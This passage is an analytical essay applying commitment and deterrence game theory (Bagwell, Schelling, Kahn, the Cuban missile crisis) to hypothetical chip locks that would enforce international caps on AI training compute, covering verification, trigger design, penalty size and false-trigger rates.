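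Automation made MPs more cautious without making them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology that nobody can bargain with, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters if a machine was involved. They didn't test either explanation. In the first study, belief in the threat explained only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on the public's willingness to defy the threat, so the public had other motives too.

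One of those motives could be fear of an accident. In the first study, participants thought that an automatic system made Russia over 13 points more likely to launch by mistake, without NATO having crossed the line. The MPs saw almost no difference (28.2% and 26.3%), perhaps because they assumed that a state would test such a system thoroughly. This fear could help the side making the threat by making the situation more frightening, or hurt it by weakening the promise not to launch if the other side complies. On balance, the public in these studies became more cautious.

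In both nuclear versions, participants learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, so they didn't have to judge whether Putin was telling the truth. In the automatic version, they also learned that the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this design to compare two strong threats, and they accept that doubt about whether a system is on could greatly weaken its effect. The 12.3 points therefore measure how much automation adds to a threat when the other side has already verified that it is automatic.

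The chip lock probably gains less from automation than a nuclear threat does. It's hard to believe that a leader would start a nuclear war over Estonia, so taking the decision away from the leader removes a good reason for doubt. It's much easier to believe that B's ministers would punish a violation when doing so would lead only to a quarrel. B's main doubt about A's lock is whether it exists and works as A claims, and B won't know for certain.

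### Why a small chance of misreading matters

The economist Kyle Bagwell concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other side observes the commitment with even slight noise.

His example has a leader, who moves first, and a follower. The leader chooses whether to commit, and the follower then chooses whether to yield or stand firm. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs, with the leader's first:

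| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader commits** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader doesn't commit** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower can't see the leader's choice, the leader does better by not committing whatever the follower does, scoring 6 instead of 5 or 4 instead of 3. The follower can work this out and stands firm, so each scores 4.

Now suppose the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly. If the leader commits, the follower yields, because he gets 2 by yielding and 1 by standing firm, and the leader gets 5. If the leader doesn't commit, the follower stands firm and the leader gets 4. The leader therefore commits, although once the follower has yielded he would prefer not to have committed.

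Next, suppose the follower receives a report that is right 99 times in 100. If she is certain that the leader will commit, she will treat a report that he hasn't as one of the rare errors and yield anyway. The leader can see that she will yield whichever report she gets, so he doesn't commit, and collects 6. Her certainty was therefore mistaken, and the two can't be in equilibrium, a situation in which neither could do better by changing only their own choice. If she is instead certain that he won't commit, she stands firm whichever report she gets, and he does best by not committing. This is an equilibrium, the same one as when she saw nothing.

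The argument works for any error rate above zero, because the commitment fails when the follower stops paying attention to the report, even if the report would rarely mislead her.

A and B could fall into this trap. Suppose A announces that its locks are genuine and permanent, and B sends inspectors who are right 99% of the time. B then decides whether to let its own locks come into force. If it goes ahead, it gets its usual 3 if A's locks are genuine and −4 if they are fake. If it refuses, it gets 0. B therefore does better to go ahead if it thinks the probability that A's locks are genuine is above 4/7, or about 57%.

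If B's government is already certain that A's locks are genuine, it will go ahead even if its inspectors report that they are fake, so A will do better with fake locks. If B always refuses after a bad report, however, A expects 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 with genuine locks and 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 with fake ones, so it has good reason to install genuine ones. But B would then sometimes have to walk away from an agreement that it believes A is keeping.

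### The replies to Bagwell

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on allowing only pure strategies, in which each player does one thing with certainty. If players may choose at random with fixed probabilities, the game has another equilibrium, whose outcome is close to that of full commitment when the noise is small.

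In Bagwell's example with a 99% accurate report, the leader commits 99% of the time. A report that he hasn't committed is then as likely to be wrong as right, because each case happens in about one game in a hundred. After such a report, the follower's two options are worth the same to her, and she yields about 49% of the time. If she yielded more often, the leader would stop committing, and if she yielded less often, he would always commit. The leader's average payoff is about 4.99, compared with 5 under perfect observation. Turocy's calculations show that an equilibrium with a high probability of commitment survives as long as the report is at least 75% accurate.

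Governments don't choose at random, but the mixed equilibrium can also be read as showing that a commitment works when the other side keeps a little doubt. If B starts out 99% sure that A's locks are genuine, a bad verdict from its inspectors lowers that to 50%, which is below the 57% B needs, so B refuses. Because B is slightly suspicious, the inspections can change its decision, and A, knowing this, has a reason to install genuine locks.

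The game still has Bagwell's equilibrium, in which nobody commits, and a third in which the leader commits only rarely. Van Damme and Hurkens offered a theory of why rational players would settle on the equilibrium close to full commitment. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, tested this with models in which populations of players gradually learn or copy successful strategies. In most of these models the players could end up without commitment, and in typical cases that was the only long-run result, however small the noise. In one class of models it was the long-run result once the number of players exceeded one divided by the error rate, so more than 100 players for a 1% error. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in typical games with several leaders and followers, at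 least one outcome under perfect observation survives small noise, exactly or approximately.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had 120 economics students in Berlin play the game. They divided the students into three groups of 40, in which reports of the leader's choice were 100%, 99% or 90% accurate. In the two noisy groups, each leader put a written choice in an envelope and drew a numbered chip from an urn to determine whether the experimenters would write the true choice or the false one on the outside, which was all the follower saw. Everyone played five rounds for money, against a new opponent each time.

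With 99% accuracy, 13 of the 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the last. With 90% accuracy, the figures were 7 and 14. In a further session with 22 students and ten rounds at 90% accuracy, only 3 of 11 leaders committed in the first round, but 9 did in each of the last three. The followers mostly believed the report. In the noisy groups, they stood firm only 16 of the 212 times they read that their leader had committed. Leaders learned that followers would believe the report and that committing was therefore to their advantage.

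This is good evidence against the prediction that a little noise eliminates commitment among people who have practised. It is weaker support for the models that predict commitment in the long run, since five or ten rounds are few. It is also less reassuring about governments, because a state that binds its AI industry will do so once, without practice. The first rounds are the closer comparison, and in those a 10% error rate put most leaders off committing. With 1% noise, there was no significant difference from perfect observation even in the first round, which suggests that accuracy matters more when nobody has experience.

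### When looking costs something

In Bagwell's model, the follower gets a report of the leader's move for free, but inspecting chips and data centres is expensive. The economists Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, studied followers who must pay to see what the leader has done.

If B is certain that A's locks are genuine, B won't pay for an inspection that would only confirm this. A expects B not to check, so it leaves out the locks. In the contests that Morgan and Várdy studied, where rivals spend effort to win a prize, the advantage of committing disappears, however small the cost of looking. Their later paper *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) extends the result to many standard games, where a small cost of looking leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if looking were impossible.

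They also found an important exception. In a contest, the follower can pay to see how much effort the leader made. In what they call a tournament, she can pay to see how effective the effort was, and commitment keeps its full value if the price of looking is low enough. A plausible reason is that she can work out how hard a rational leader will try, but not how well the effort will go. B is in the same position with A's locks. It may be able to predict from A's interests that A will try to build them, but not whether A's engineers have made them tamper-proof, so B learns something by testing the chips even if it trusts A completely.

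Other changes to the model also restore the advantage of committing. Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* lets the follower choose how precise a view of the leader's move to buy, rather than offering only a perfect view or none. If the leader is the favourite to win and somewhat unpredictable, the follower finds an imperfect view worth buying, and the leader keeps the benefit of committing. Morgan and Várdy found that commitment also regains its value if players are not fully rational. Kerschbamer argues that, in practice, information about an earlier move will nearly always be worth something to the later player, and that this is enough to make committing worthwhile.

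Kerschbamer's point seems right for A and B at the start, when neither knows the other's engineers or trusts its ministers. But the danger grows as the agreement succeeds. After ten years of clean inspections, a finance minister in B could reasonably ask why the country still pays for them, and if B stopped paying, A would lose its reason to keep its locks in working order. An agreement can avoid this by fixing the number of inspections and paying for them in advance, so that no official decides each year whether to fund them.

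### What B would have to inspect

Some commitments are easy to see. An enemy can watch a bridge burn, and a driver can see a steering wheel fly out of the other car. But a chip with a rule inside it looks the same after someone removes the rule. B's inspectors would have to establish several facts, each of which requires a different kind of access.

The inspectors would begin with the chips' design. They would need to read the circuit plans and the built-in software, find the instruction that stops the chip when the sensors report a run above the cap, and search for any way around it. Finding the instruction is much easier than showing there is no secret override, because a modern chip contains billions of tiny components and a hidden switch needs very few of them.

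Then they have to show that the chips in A's data centres match the design. If A chooses which chips to hand over, it will hand over good ones, so the inspectors must pick chips at random from working machines and take some apart. Even a small sample can work quite well, because a secret run above the cap needs many chips. If a tenth of A's chips had no lock, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them only about one time in 200. If only one chip in a thousand had no lock, the same sample would miss them 95% of the time, but so few chips could not train much.

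The inspectors must also find out who can change the rule. Manufacturers send out new versions of a chip's built-in software, and the chip accepts only those signed with a secret digital key. If A's government can obtain that key, it can delete the lock overnight, so its commitment is not irrevocable. To prevent this, the rule must be part of the physical circuit, or any change must require a key from each state. B would have to generate and guard its own key, because A can't prove that it has no copy.

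A genuine lock is useless if it receives false information. B needs to know that the sensors measure what they should and that the chips respond to them. The most convincing check is a live test, in which inspectors start a run above the cap in one hall of a data centre and see whether the machines stop. A successful test shows only that the lock worked in that hall on that day, so the inspectors would have to repeat it elsewhere with little warning.

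Finally, A may have chips in a building it hasn't declared. Examining the declared chips won't reveal them, so B would have to compare factory output with the number of chips it has counted, and look for unexplained demand for electricity. This may be the weakest part of the verification, since an undeclared store of ordinary chips would make all the other findings irrelevant.

With the scores used so far, B needs to be only 57% sure that A is really bound. But that figure depends on how much B would lose if it were deceived. If B would lose 20 points instead of 4 by being overtaken, it would have to be 87% sure, and the inspections would have to be much better. A government that thinks a short lead in AI could be decisive will demand far more proof than one that expects to catch up.

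The inspected state also has reason to object, because inspectors who can check a chip for hidden switches can also learn how to copy it, and A's most advanced chips are among its most valuable secrets. A might agree to show B its designs only if B's became visible at the same moment. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, a theoretical paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, models devices that reveal private information only on agreed conditions, and identifies cases in which they allow full cooperation when unconditional disclosure doesn't. It's unclear whether two rival states could build such a device for chip designs, because the device would need inspecting too.

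B's decision-makers also have to believe in the commitment. A technical report may satisfy B's inspectors, but if no minister can follow it, the ministers have only the inspectors' word. In the British studies, citizens and MPs drew different conclusions from the same description of an automatic system, even though both groups were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed it.

### Publishing the trigger

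A state can't avoid setting off a device if it doesn't know what sets it off. For a lock to deter, A and B must both know the cap and what the sensors count as exceeding it. But the same information can help a state cheat.

Suppose the cap is 100 units of computation and the sensors cover every data centre above a certain size. A state that wants to go further can train one system with 99 units, then start again from the result and call it a new run. It can divide 150 units between two sites and combine the results, or use many data centres that are just too small to have sensors. A human inspector who discovered any of this would call it a violation, but the lock would do nothing. Kahn's problem of writing clear rules also helps cheats, because a trigger has to be simple for a machine to recognise it, and that makes it easy to avoid.

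Keeping the trigger vague would make cheating riskier, but it would also harm honest states. A company in B that didn't know whether its next run was allowed would either stay far below the cap or risk going over it, and each accidental lock would look to B like a broken promise.

The two states could publish the rule and the response but keep some of the detection secret, just as tax authorities publish the tax law but don't say whose accounts they will audit. Each state could know that checks happen at random, and how often on average, without knowing when the next one is. They could also agree on what the sensors measure while letting each side place some of its own sensors in the other's data centres. This makes evasion harder, but each government would have to accept a lock triggered by equipment it has never examined, and it would want good evidence that the equipment was sound.

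They could also set the cap well below the level that worries them. If a run becomes dangerous at 300 units and the cap is 100, a state that stays just under the cap does no harm, and one that cheats by combining runs has to combine more than three to become a threat. But the cap then also forbids runs between 100 and 300 units, many of which would be profitable and safe.

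## How large and how certain should the automatic response be?

Once B believes the lock works and both states know what sets it off, they have to decide how much damage it should do. It could stop a single training run for a day or permanently shut down every large data centre in the country.

### The smallest response that deters

A gains 2 by breaking the cap while B keeps to it. The response cost, *F*, is what A loses when the lock acts. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that the lock acts during a year in which A is cheating. Cheating therefore costs A an average of *d* × *F* a year. If the lock never acts by mistake, it deters A as long as

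*d* × *F* ≥ *G*

With *G* = 2 and an 80% chance of detection, *F* must be at least 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5. If the sensors catch only half of all violations, *F* must be at least 4, and if they catch one in five, it must be at least 10. A state that hides chips from the inspectors lowers the chance of detection, *d*, without tampering with the lock, so a response that was just large enough becomes too small.

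The 2.5 includes any gain A loses because the lock stopped its run. If the lock acts early enough to deprive A of the whole 2, it needs to inflict only another 0.5 of losses, perhaps some weeks of idle data centres. A fine, or a lock that acts after the run has finished, would have to inflict the full 2.5, because A would keep the system it trained.

B also has to guess how tempted A is. If B's experts estimate A's temptation at 2 but A's leaders privately put it at 3, a response of 2.5 fails. A response of 4 would deter any government whose temptation is below 3.2, so some margin is sensible. But any fixed margin would be too small if AI made the prize ten times larger, since *F* would then have to be 25.

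### What is wrong with threatening too much?

Suppose each state would lose 1,000 on the same scale if a doomsday machine went off. The number is arbitrary, but it is more than each state gains from the cap in three centuries. With the same sensors, A would lose an average of 800 by cheating, 400 times the loss needed to deter it. The machine would deter A even if the sensors noticed only one violation in 500.

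An excessive threat can seem to have no downside. Schelling pointed out that someone who wins cooperation by promising too large a reward has to deliver all of it, but someone whose excessive threat works never has to carry it out. If nothing could go wrong, B would have no reason to prefer a loss of 2.5 to a loss of 1,000.

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, a study of the Cuban missile crisis, explain why this reasoning fails. The opponent may defy the threat, or may comply and be punished anyway by mistake, so the sensible threat is the smallest one that works. Suppose there is a 1% chance that A cheats despite the doomsday machine, because its leaders misunderstood the rule or didn't believe in the device. B's expected loss is then 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8, more than the 3 it gains from the cap.

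### Making a large threat smaller by chance

Sometimes the only available threat is too large. Schelling imagines someone who wants to threaten another person with tear gas but has only a grenade, which would kill them both. He can make the threat smaller by threatening a certain percentage chance that the grenade will go off.

The doomsday machine could likewise draw a random number when the sensors report a violation and destroy both states with probability *q*. This deters A if 0.8 × *q* × 1,000 is at least 2, so a *q* of 0.25%, or one chance in 400, is enough.

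Chance can also make a threat believable when a person controls the weapon. If a leader says that he *may* start a nuclear war, the choice is still his, and his opponent will guess that he would rather not. In what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance", the leader instead gets into a situation that could end in war even if he doesn't want one, through a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread move. In Schelling's example, nobody believes a man in a rowing boat who says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", but they may believe him if he starts rocking it. Schelling defined this tactic, brinkmanship, as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that one doesn't completely control. *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship* (Powell, 2009) describes the same shift from threatening a massive attack to threatening steps that make one more likely.

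Schelling's ideal device for this was a little black box containing a roulette wheel. Its owner tells the Russians that the wheel will spin once a day, that a certain number will set off total war, and that he can't stop it until they meet his demands. Schelling thought the tactic might be safer the more automatic it was, because the enemy would have less reason to hold out and test the owner's nerve.

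The box compels the other side to do something, whereas the chip lock deters it from starting something. A threat meant to compel takes effect at once, and the risk builds up while the other side decides. If the wheel has a 0.25% chance of causing war each day, the total risk is about 7% after a month and 60% after a year. A proposal to make a rival dismantle data centres it has already built would have this problem, and would make sense only if the rival could comply quickly. A and B agreed on the cap before either broke it, so their device can sit idle until a violation.

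### Effective and tolerable

A risky threat has to be large enough to change the opponent's mind and small enough for the threatener to accept. Schelling worked out both limits in a simple game. The opponent gets 0 by complying, 1 by defying without punishment, and −*X* if the threatener carries out the punishment. For the threatener, the same three outcomes are worth 1, 0 and −*Y*. If the punishment follows defiance with probability π, the threat is effective when π is greater than 1/(1 + *X*).

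The threat may also fail for some unrelated reason, such as a garbled message or an opponent who doesn't mind the punishment. If the chance of this is *P*, the threat is worth making only when π is less than (1 − *P*)/(*PY*). For a usable threat, π must lie between this upper limit and the lower one. If *P*/(1 − *P*) is greater than (1 + *X*)/*Y*, the lower limit is above the upper one, and no threat is worth making.

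For A and B, the calculation has to account for imperfect sensors. Without an agreement, both race and B gets 0. With the random doomsday machine, B gets 3 if A keeps to the cap. If A cheats, B loses 4 because A is racing alone, plus an average of 800*q* from the machine. B should accept the machine only if 3(1 − *P*) − *P*(4 + 800*q*) is at least 0.

| Chance that A cheats anyway (*P*) | Smallest *q* that deters A | Largest *q* that B can tolerate |
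|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.25% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 37% |
| 10% | 0.25% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 0.25% | 0.38% |
| 40% | 0.25% | 0.06% (no usable threat) |

Once *P* exceeds one third, any risk large enough to deter A is more than B should accept. B can tolerate certain destruction only if the chance that A cheats anyway is below about 0.37%. Nobody could be that sure about a foreign government, so a doomsday machine that always fires is a bad bet even for a state that cares only about average outcomes.

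The chip lock is much easier to tolerate because it harms only the violator. If A cheats, B loses nothing from the lock, so the term 800*q* disappears. B should then accept the agreement as long as it is at least 57% sure that A will keep to the cap, even if the lock doesn't reduce the damage when A cheats. But the risk that B's own chips will lock by mistake could make the lock intolerable to B.

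### How well can anyone control the risk?

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded their removal. Dixit and colleagues read the blockade as this kind of risky threat. Kennedy was in effect telling Khrushchev that neither of them wanted nuclear war, that the blockade might lead to it anyway, and that Khrushchev could end the danger by withdrawing the missiles.

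Soon neither leader could set the level of danger. The US Navy mostly followed its standard blockade procedures, although the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had explicitly told it to be gentler. A Soviet commander in Cuba shot down an American spy plane because he read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. The crew of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo that the Americans didn't know was on board.

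Those involved also disagreed widely about the risk of war. On the day the blockade began, Kennedy put it at 20%, and he reportedly later put it between one in three and one in two. Daniel Ellsberg, a young analyst in one of the working groups, and his immediate superiors put it between one in 1,000 and one in 100, because they thought American superiority would force Khrushchev to back down. Ellsberg hadn't known how far the leaders were losing control, and he later decided that the higher estimates had been right. In the table above, if there is a 10% chance that A cheats anyway, the largest tolerable risk is about 12 times the smallest effective one, whereas the 1962 estimates differed by a factor of up to 500. A leader who is that unsure of the risk can't know whether a threat falls within that range.

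Dixit and colleagues model the crisis as a game of Chicken played over thirteen days. Each day either side can concede. If neither does, catastrophe follows with a probability that rises daily and that neither side can change. Each side knows how bad a war would be for itself but can only guess how bad it would be for the other. A side that fears war more concedes earlier, so a rival still holding out late in the crisis, when the risk is highest, is probably a tough one. Using numbers consistent with the estimates of people involved, they find that the risk of nuclear war was "frighteningly high".

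A machine that draws random numbers would fix the probability exactly, which Kennedy could not do, but B would have to verify the setting. An honest machine set to 0.25% would need about 1,200 test draws for a 95% chance of at least one hit, so inspectors could run hundreds of draws without noticing that A's engineers had secretly set *q* to zero. They would therefore have to examine how the machine generates its numbers and make sure that nobody could change it afterwards. A response that follows every detected violation is far easier to check, since one test shows whether it works.

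### A small risk of ruin or a certain small loss?

Punishing a detected violation with a certain loss of 2.5 or with a 0.25% chance of losing 1,000 gives the same expected loss, but Kahn suspected that the two would not deter governments equally. In a passage of *On Thermonuclear War* that Wohlstetter reprints, he says that a criminal might be better deterred by the certainty of a small punishment, but "nations may be better deterred by a small risk of utter destruction".

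This makes some sense, because a leader can pass a small loss on to taxpayers but not the destruction of his country. If A's leaders dread destruction so much that they count it as a loss of 5,000 instead of 1,000, a *q* of 0.05% is enough to deter them.

But B's leaders would face the same destruction. If they dread it equally, the largest risk they can tolerate also falls by a factor of five. With a 10% chance that A cheats anyway, it drops from 2.9% to about 0.6%. The range has moved down, but the upper limit is still about 12 times the lower one, so B has no more room for error than before. Kahn's remark would favour the risky threat only if the target feared ruin more than the threatening state did. Even then, the people living under the threat might not accept it. Kahn reports offering people a choice between an invulnerable deterrent with a 1% risk of accidental war and one that was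 safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most chose the second.

However, governments may ignore very small chances. A device with *q* at 0.25% does nothing after 399 out of 400 detected violations. Schelling observed that surviving a round of Russian roulette is no reason to think the game is safe, but a minister who wants to cheat may well conclude that it is. The other side may also decide that an unpunished violation has ended the agreement. If the response is small but certain, both states see it work the first time it is needed.

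Kahn did not want to rely on the threat of general war for everything either. He argued that threatening it over minor provocations is too dangerous to live with if the threat is credible, and gives no reliable protection if it isn't. He concluded that the West would need limited forces to deal with small and moderate provocations.

Schelling treated chance mainly as a way to divide a threat that can't be divided otherwise. He noted that lowering the probability reduces the expected loss for both sides in the same proportion, while a smaller punishment can be designed to hurt one side more than the other. A and B don't need a lottery, because chips can be locked one hall at a time, for any number of days, and only in the state that broke the cap. A state with only an indivisible weapon might need one, but the device would still do unlimited damage in the rare case when it fired, which is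 what Kahn objected to.

### One large response or several steps?

If every violation brings the same response, a state that has decided to break the rule has no reason to break it only slightly. Schelling argued that under massive retaliation, an enemy who expects an all-out reply to any attack has every incentive to begin with an all-out attack.

Suppose a new government in A is much more tempted to cheat than anyone expected. It would gain 6 from a run slightly above the cap and 9 from one far above it. The lock imposes a penalty of 6.5 whatever the size of the violation, or 5.2 on average with 80% detection. The small violation is then worth 0.8 to A and the large one 3.8, so A chooses the large one. If the penalty is only 2.5 for a small violation and 6.5 for a large one, the small violation is worth 4 and the large one still 3.8, so A still cheats but chooses the smaller, less dangerous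 violation.

Detection already supplies part of this effect, because a run far above the cap needs more chips and electricity, so the sensors are more likely to catch it. If they catch half of the small violations and 90% of the large ones, a single response of 4 gives a cheat an average loss of 2 for a small violation and 3.6 for a large one. A and B might then need only two or three steps.

Graduated responses are vulnerable to what Schelling called "salami tactics", in which an opponent takes a slice at a time, each too thin to justify a strong reply. Kennedy's blockade had no firm deadline, and by its second day his advisers worried that the Soviets would wait it out. Dixit and colleagues report that Khrushchev grew bolder partly because the navy was enforcing the blockade so mildly. With a graduated chip lock, A could repeatedly exceed the cap by just less than the amount that triggers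 the next response. A company that earns more from the extra computation than it loses from the first step will accept the loss and exceed the cap.

So the condition *d* × *F* ≥ *G* has to hold at every step, and the expected penalty has to rise by at least as much as the gain from one step to the next. Repeat violations should count as larger ones, or a cheat can stay on the lowest step indefinitely. Each step also needs a threshold that a machine can recognise, so a long ladder brings back the difficulty Kahn saw in writing a criminal code for a computer. A short ladder avoids most of these problems if the penalty on its first step already exceeds the gain from a small violation.

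Schelling also combined steps with chance. He described American forces in Europe as a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily risk of general war rose as an enemy moved from one wire to the next. This design makes sense when the final punishment is a nuclear war that nobody would choose to start, but chance adds little when the harshest step is survivable.

### Committing to visible signals instead of a response

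A state can also automate how it warns the other side and leave the response itself to its leaders. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a state that holds something a challenger wants. Only the state knows whether it would fight for it (high-resolve) or back down (low-resolve).

The state could show its resolve by spending money on exercises or deployments. A low-resolve state can do that too, so the signal has to cost at least as much as a successful bluff is worth. Suppose a low-resolve state values the disputed territory at 10, and the challenger would hold back 60% of the time if it were sure the state would fight. A successful bluff would then be worth 6, so a high-resolve state has to spend at least 6 to distinguish itself.

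Sawada and colleagues consider a state that adopts a public rule before it knows how much it will care about the issue. The rule, in a law or an algorithm, fixes which visible step the state will take at each level of resolve. Under the rule, a low-resolve state can't copy a high-resolve one, so the steps now only have to look different, and the state can use the visible step that lowers its payoff least. In the example, a step that lowers the payoff by 1 could replace one that lowers it by 6.

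The best rule can also make the costly step a signal of low resolve. If high resolve is more likely than not, the state should take the step only when its resolve is low, because it will then take it less often. With an 80% chance of high resolve, the average cost is 0.2 under this rule, 0.8 under the ordinary rule of taking the step when resolve is high, and 4.8 with no rule.

The rule makes signalling cheaper, but it doesn't make war less likely than expensive signals would. In both cases, war breaks out only when a high-resolve state meets a challenger that nothing could deter. Leaders can instead tie their hands by staking their reputation on standing firm, so that backing down would lose them support at home. If they can put enough support at risk, this serves the state's interests better than the signalling rule does, though it can also draw a low-resolve state into a war it would have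 avoided. If they can put only a little at risk, low-resolve states will bluff and challengers will test them, so the signalling rule is better for the state and leads to fewer wars.

Some institutions already resemble parts of such a rule. The American DEFCON system links levels of threat to fixed military preparations that a rival can see. During the Cuban crisis, McNamara warned that the Russians would notice at once if the United States lowered its alert, but also that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. Alert systems have several levels, whereas the model's best rule uses only two actions, doing nothing and taking the cheapest step. The rule has only two actions because the model assumes that resolve is either high or low, so the result doesn't show that a system with many levels of signals is better than a simple one.

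The model also assumes that the challenger reads every signal correctly and that nobody can change the rule once it is in force. Sawada and colleagues don't study signals that are easily confused or rules that a state can partly override, which they leave to later work. Both matter a great deal in practice. Small steps that look alike are easy to misread, and a state that finds its resolve is low has a strong reason to break the rule, since the challenger would learn from its compliance that an attack will succeed. An algorithm would also need a measure of resolve that officials couldn't falsify.

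For A and B, a signalling rule could cover violations that the lock can't reach, such as a training run on undeclared chips. After such a violation, B's ministers would have to decide whether to race again, and A would want to know beforehand whether they would. A law could require B to keep reserve data centres ready whenever its government was prepared to race again, and to shut them down when it wasn't. People would still make the final decision, which answers Kahn's objection about control. But if B's parliament can quickly amend the law, A has little reason to trust the reserve data centres as a sign of whether B would race.

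## How often will the device act by mistake?

A response large enough to deter cheating will sometimes hit a state that kept its word. A sensor can fail, a programmer can make an error, or an enemy agent can fake a violation, and because nobody can override the device, the innocent state suffers the full response.

### Adding mistakes to the calculation

The false-trigger rate, *f*, is the chance that A's chips lock during a year in which A keeps to the cap. An honest A therefore loses an average of *f* × *F* a year, and a cheating A loses *d* × *F*. Cheating adds only the difference between the two, so the lock deters A if

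(*d* − *f*) × *F* ≥ *G*

Without mistakes, a response of *F* = 2.5 was enough. If an honest state's chips lock in 5% of years, *F* has to be at least 2 ÷ (0.8 − 0.05) = 2.67. If they locked as often for an honest state as for a cheat, no response would deter A from cheating, because A would gain nothing by being honest.

Each state must also prefer the agreement to a race, which scores 0. It gains *B* = 3 a year from mutual restraint and loses *f* × *F* to false triggers, so joining is worthwhile only if

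*f* × *F* ≤ *B*

Deterrence needs *F* to be at least *G*/(*d* − *f*), and participation needs it to be at most *B*/*f*. Some response meets both conditions only if *G*/(*d* − *f*) is no greater than *B*/*f*. Multiplying both sides by *f* × (*d* − *f*) gives *f* × *G* ≤ *B* × *d* − *B* × *f*, and therefore

*f* ≤ *B* × *d* / (*G* + *B*)

For A and B, the limit is 3 × 0.8 ÷ 5 = 48%.

| False-trigger rate (*f*) | Smallest *F* that deters | Average yearly loss to false triggers | What is left of the benefit of 3 |
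|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.53 | 0.03 | 2.97 |
| 5% | 2.67 | 0.13 | 2.87 |
| 20% | 3.33 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 48% | 6.25 | 3 | 0 |

If an honest state's chips have a 48% chance of locking by mistake each year, the agreement is worth no more than a race. Still, a lock with a small penalty can be worthwhile even with many false alarms.

That changes if the temptation is large. Suppose A's leaders think one secret run would give them a lasting lead worth 200. The limit falls to 2.4 ÷ 203, or about 1.2%. With a false-trigger rate of 5%, the response would have to be at least 267, and an honest state would lose an average of 13 points a year in return for a benefit of 3.

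For the doomsday machine, *F* is fixed at 1,000. The machine deters A easily, so only the second condition matters, and *f* can be no higher than 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%, however good the sensors are at catching cheats. At that rate, the machine would destroy both states by mistake about once in 333 years, the time a benefit of 3 a year takes to add up to 1,000.

All these numbers are illustrative, since the scores come from an invented example. The limits above are also too generous, for four reasons. The model uses only average losses, so it treats a 1% risk of losing 100 and a certain loss of 1 as equally bad. It assumes that the agreement continues after a false trigger, although the two governments might quarrel and go back to racing. It leaves out what B might do while A's data centres stand idle. For the doomsday machine, it counts the errors of only one state's sensors, although an error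 in either state would kill everyone.

### Why most triggers may be false

Suppose a state breaks the cap in 2% of years, and the lock catches 80% of violations (*d*) and acts by mistake in 5% of years without one (*f*). Over 1,000 years, there are on average 20 years with a violation, and the lock catches 16 of them. In the other 980 years, it acts by mistake 49 times. So 49 of the 65 triggers, about three quarters, punish an innocent state, even though the sensors are 16 times as likely to report a violation when there is one as when there isn't.

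The better the lock deters cheating, the larger the share of its triggers that are false. If a state cheats only once in 500 years, about 97% of the triggers are false. Officials would see the chips lock repeatedly when no one had cheated, and they might conclude that the agreement was useless when it was working very well.

False triggers also help states that cheat. According to the extracts in Wohlstetter, Kahn expected a state caught breaking an arms agreement to accuse its accusers of inventing the evidence, or to claim that the other side had broken the agreement first. If three triggers in four really are false, a guilty government can plausibly blame the sensors.

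Small yearly risks also add up. A 1% yearly chance of a false trigger becomes 26% over 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰). If both states have locks with that error rate and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them locks by mistake in that time is 45%. A false trigger of the chip lock loses some weeks of computing, but a doomsday machine with the same error rate has about a one in four chance of killing everyone by mistake within 30 years.

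Kahn's audiences faced a similar choice, and most of them chose a vulnerable deterrent over one with a 1% chance of accidental war. Wohlstetter's summary gives no time period for the 1%, which makes a big difference. If the risk was yearly, it would add up to the same 26% over 30 years. By A's and B's scores, the audiences would then have been right to reject it, because 1% of 1,000 is an expected loss of 10 a year, more than three times what the agreement is worth.

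Informally asking people at lectures gives weak evidence of what a public would accept, but Kahn agreed with their answer. He wanted every nuclear power to fear accidental war so much that it would accept high running costs and "substantial degradations of capability" to prevent one. He would have accepted a lower *d* to get a lower *f*.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

Nobody has years of experience with a chip lock, so the best guide to its error rate is the record of military systems that also watch for a rare event. The American missile warning system had a particularly bad period in 1979 and 1980, which two senators investigated for the Armed Services Committee.

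*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how officers at four command posts dealt with a suspicious signal. They first held a conference among duty officers. If the threat seemed possible, they held a second with more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If the threat persisted, they would hold a third with the president.

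The officers held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. Four went to the second stage. The first was called after a radar picked up a falling rocket body and produced a false report of a launch, and the second after simulated data got into the live computers. The third followed a real launch of four Soviet missiles in a training exercise, one of which seemed to threaten North America. A broken chip caused the fourth. The officers had never called a third-stage conference. A machine wired to respond at the second stage would have struck four times in less than two years, although there had been no attack.

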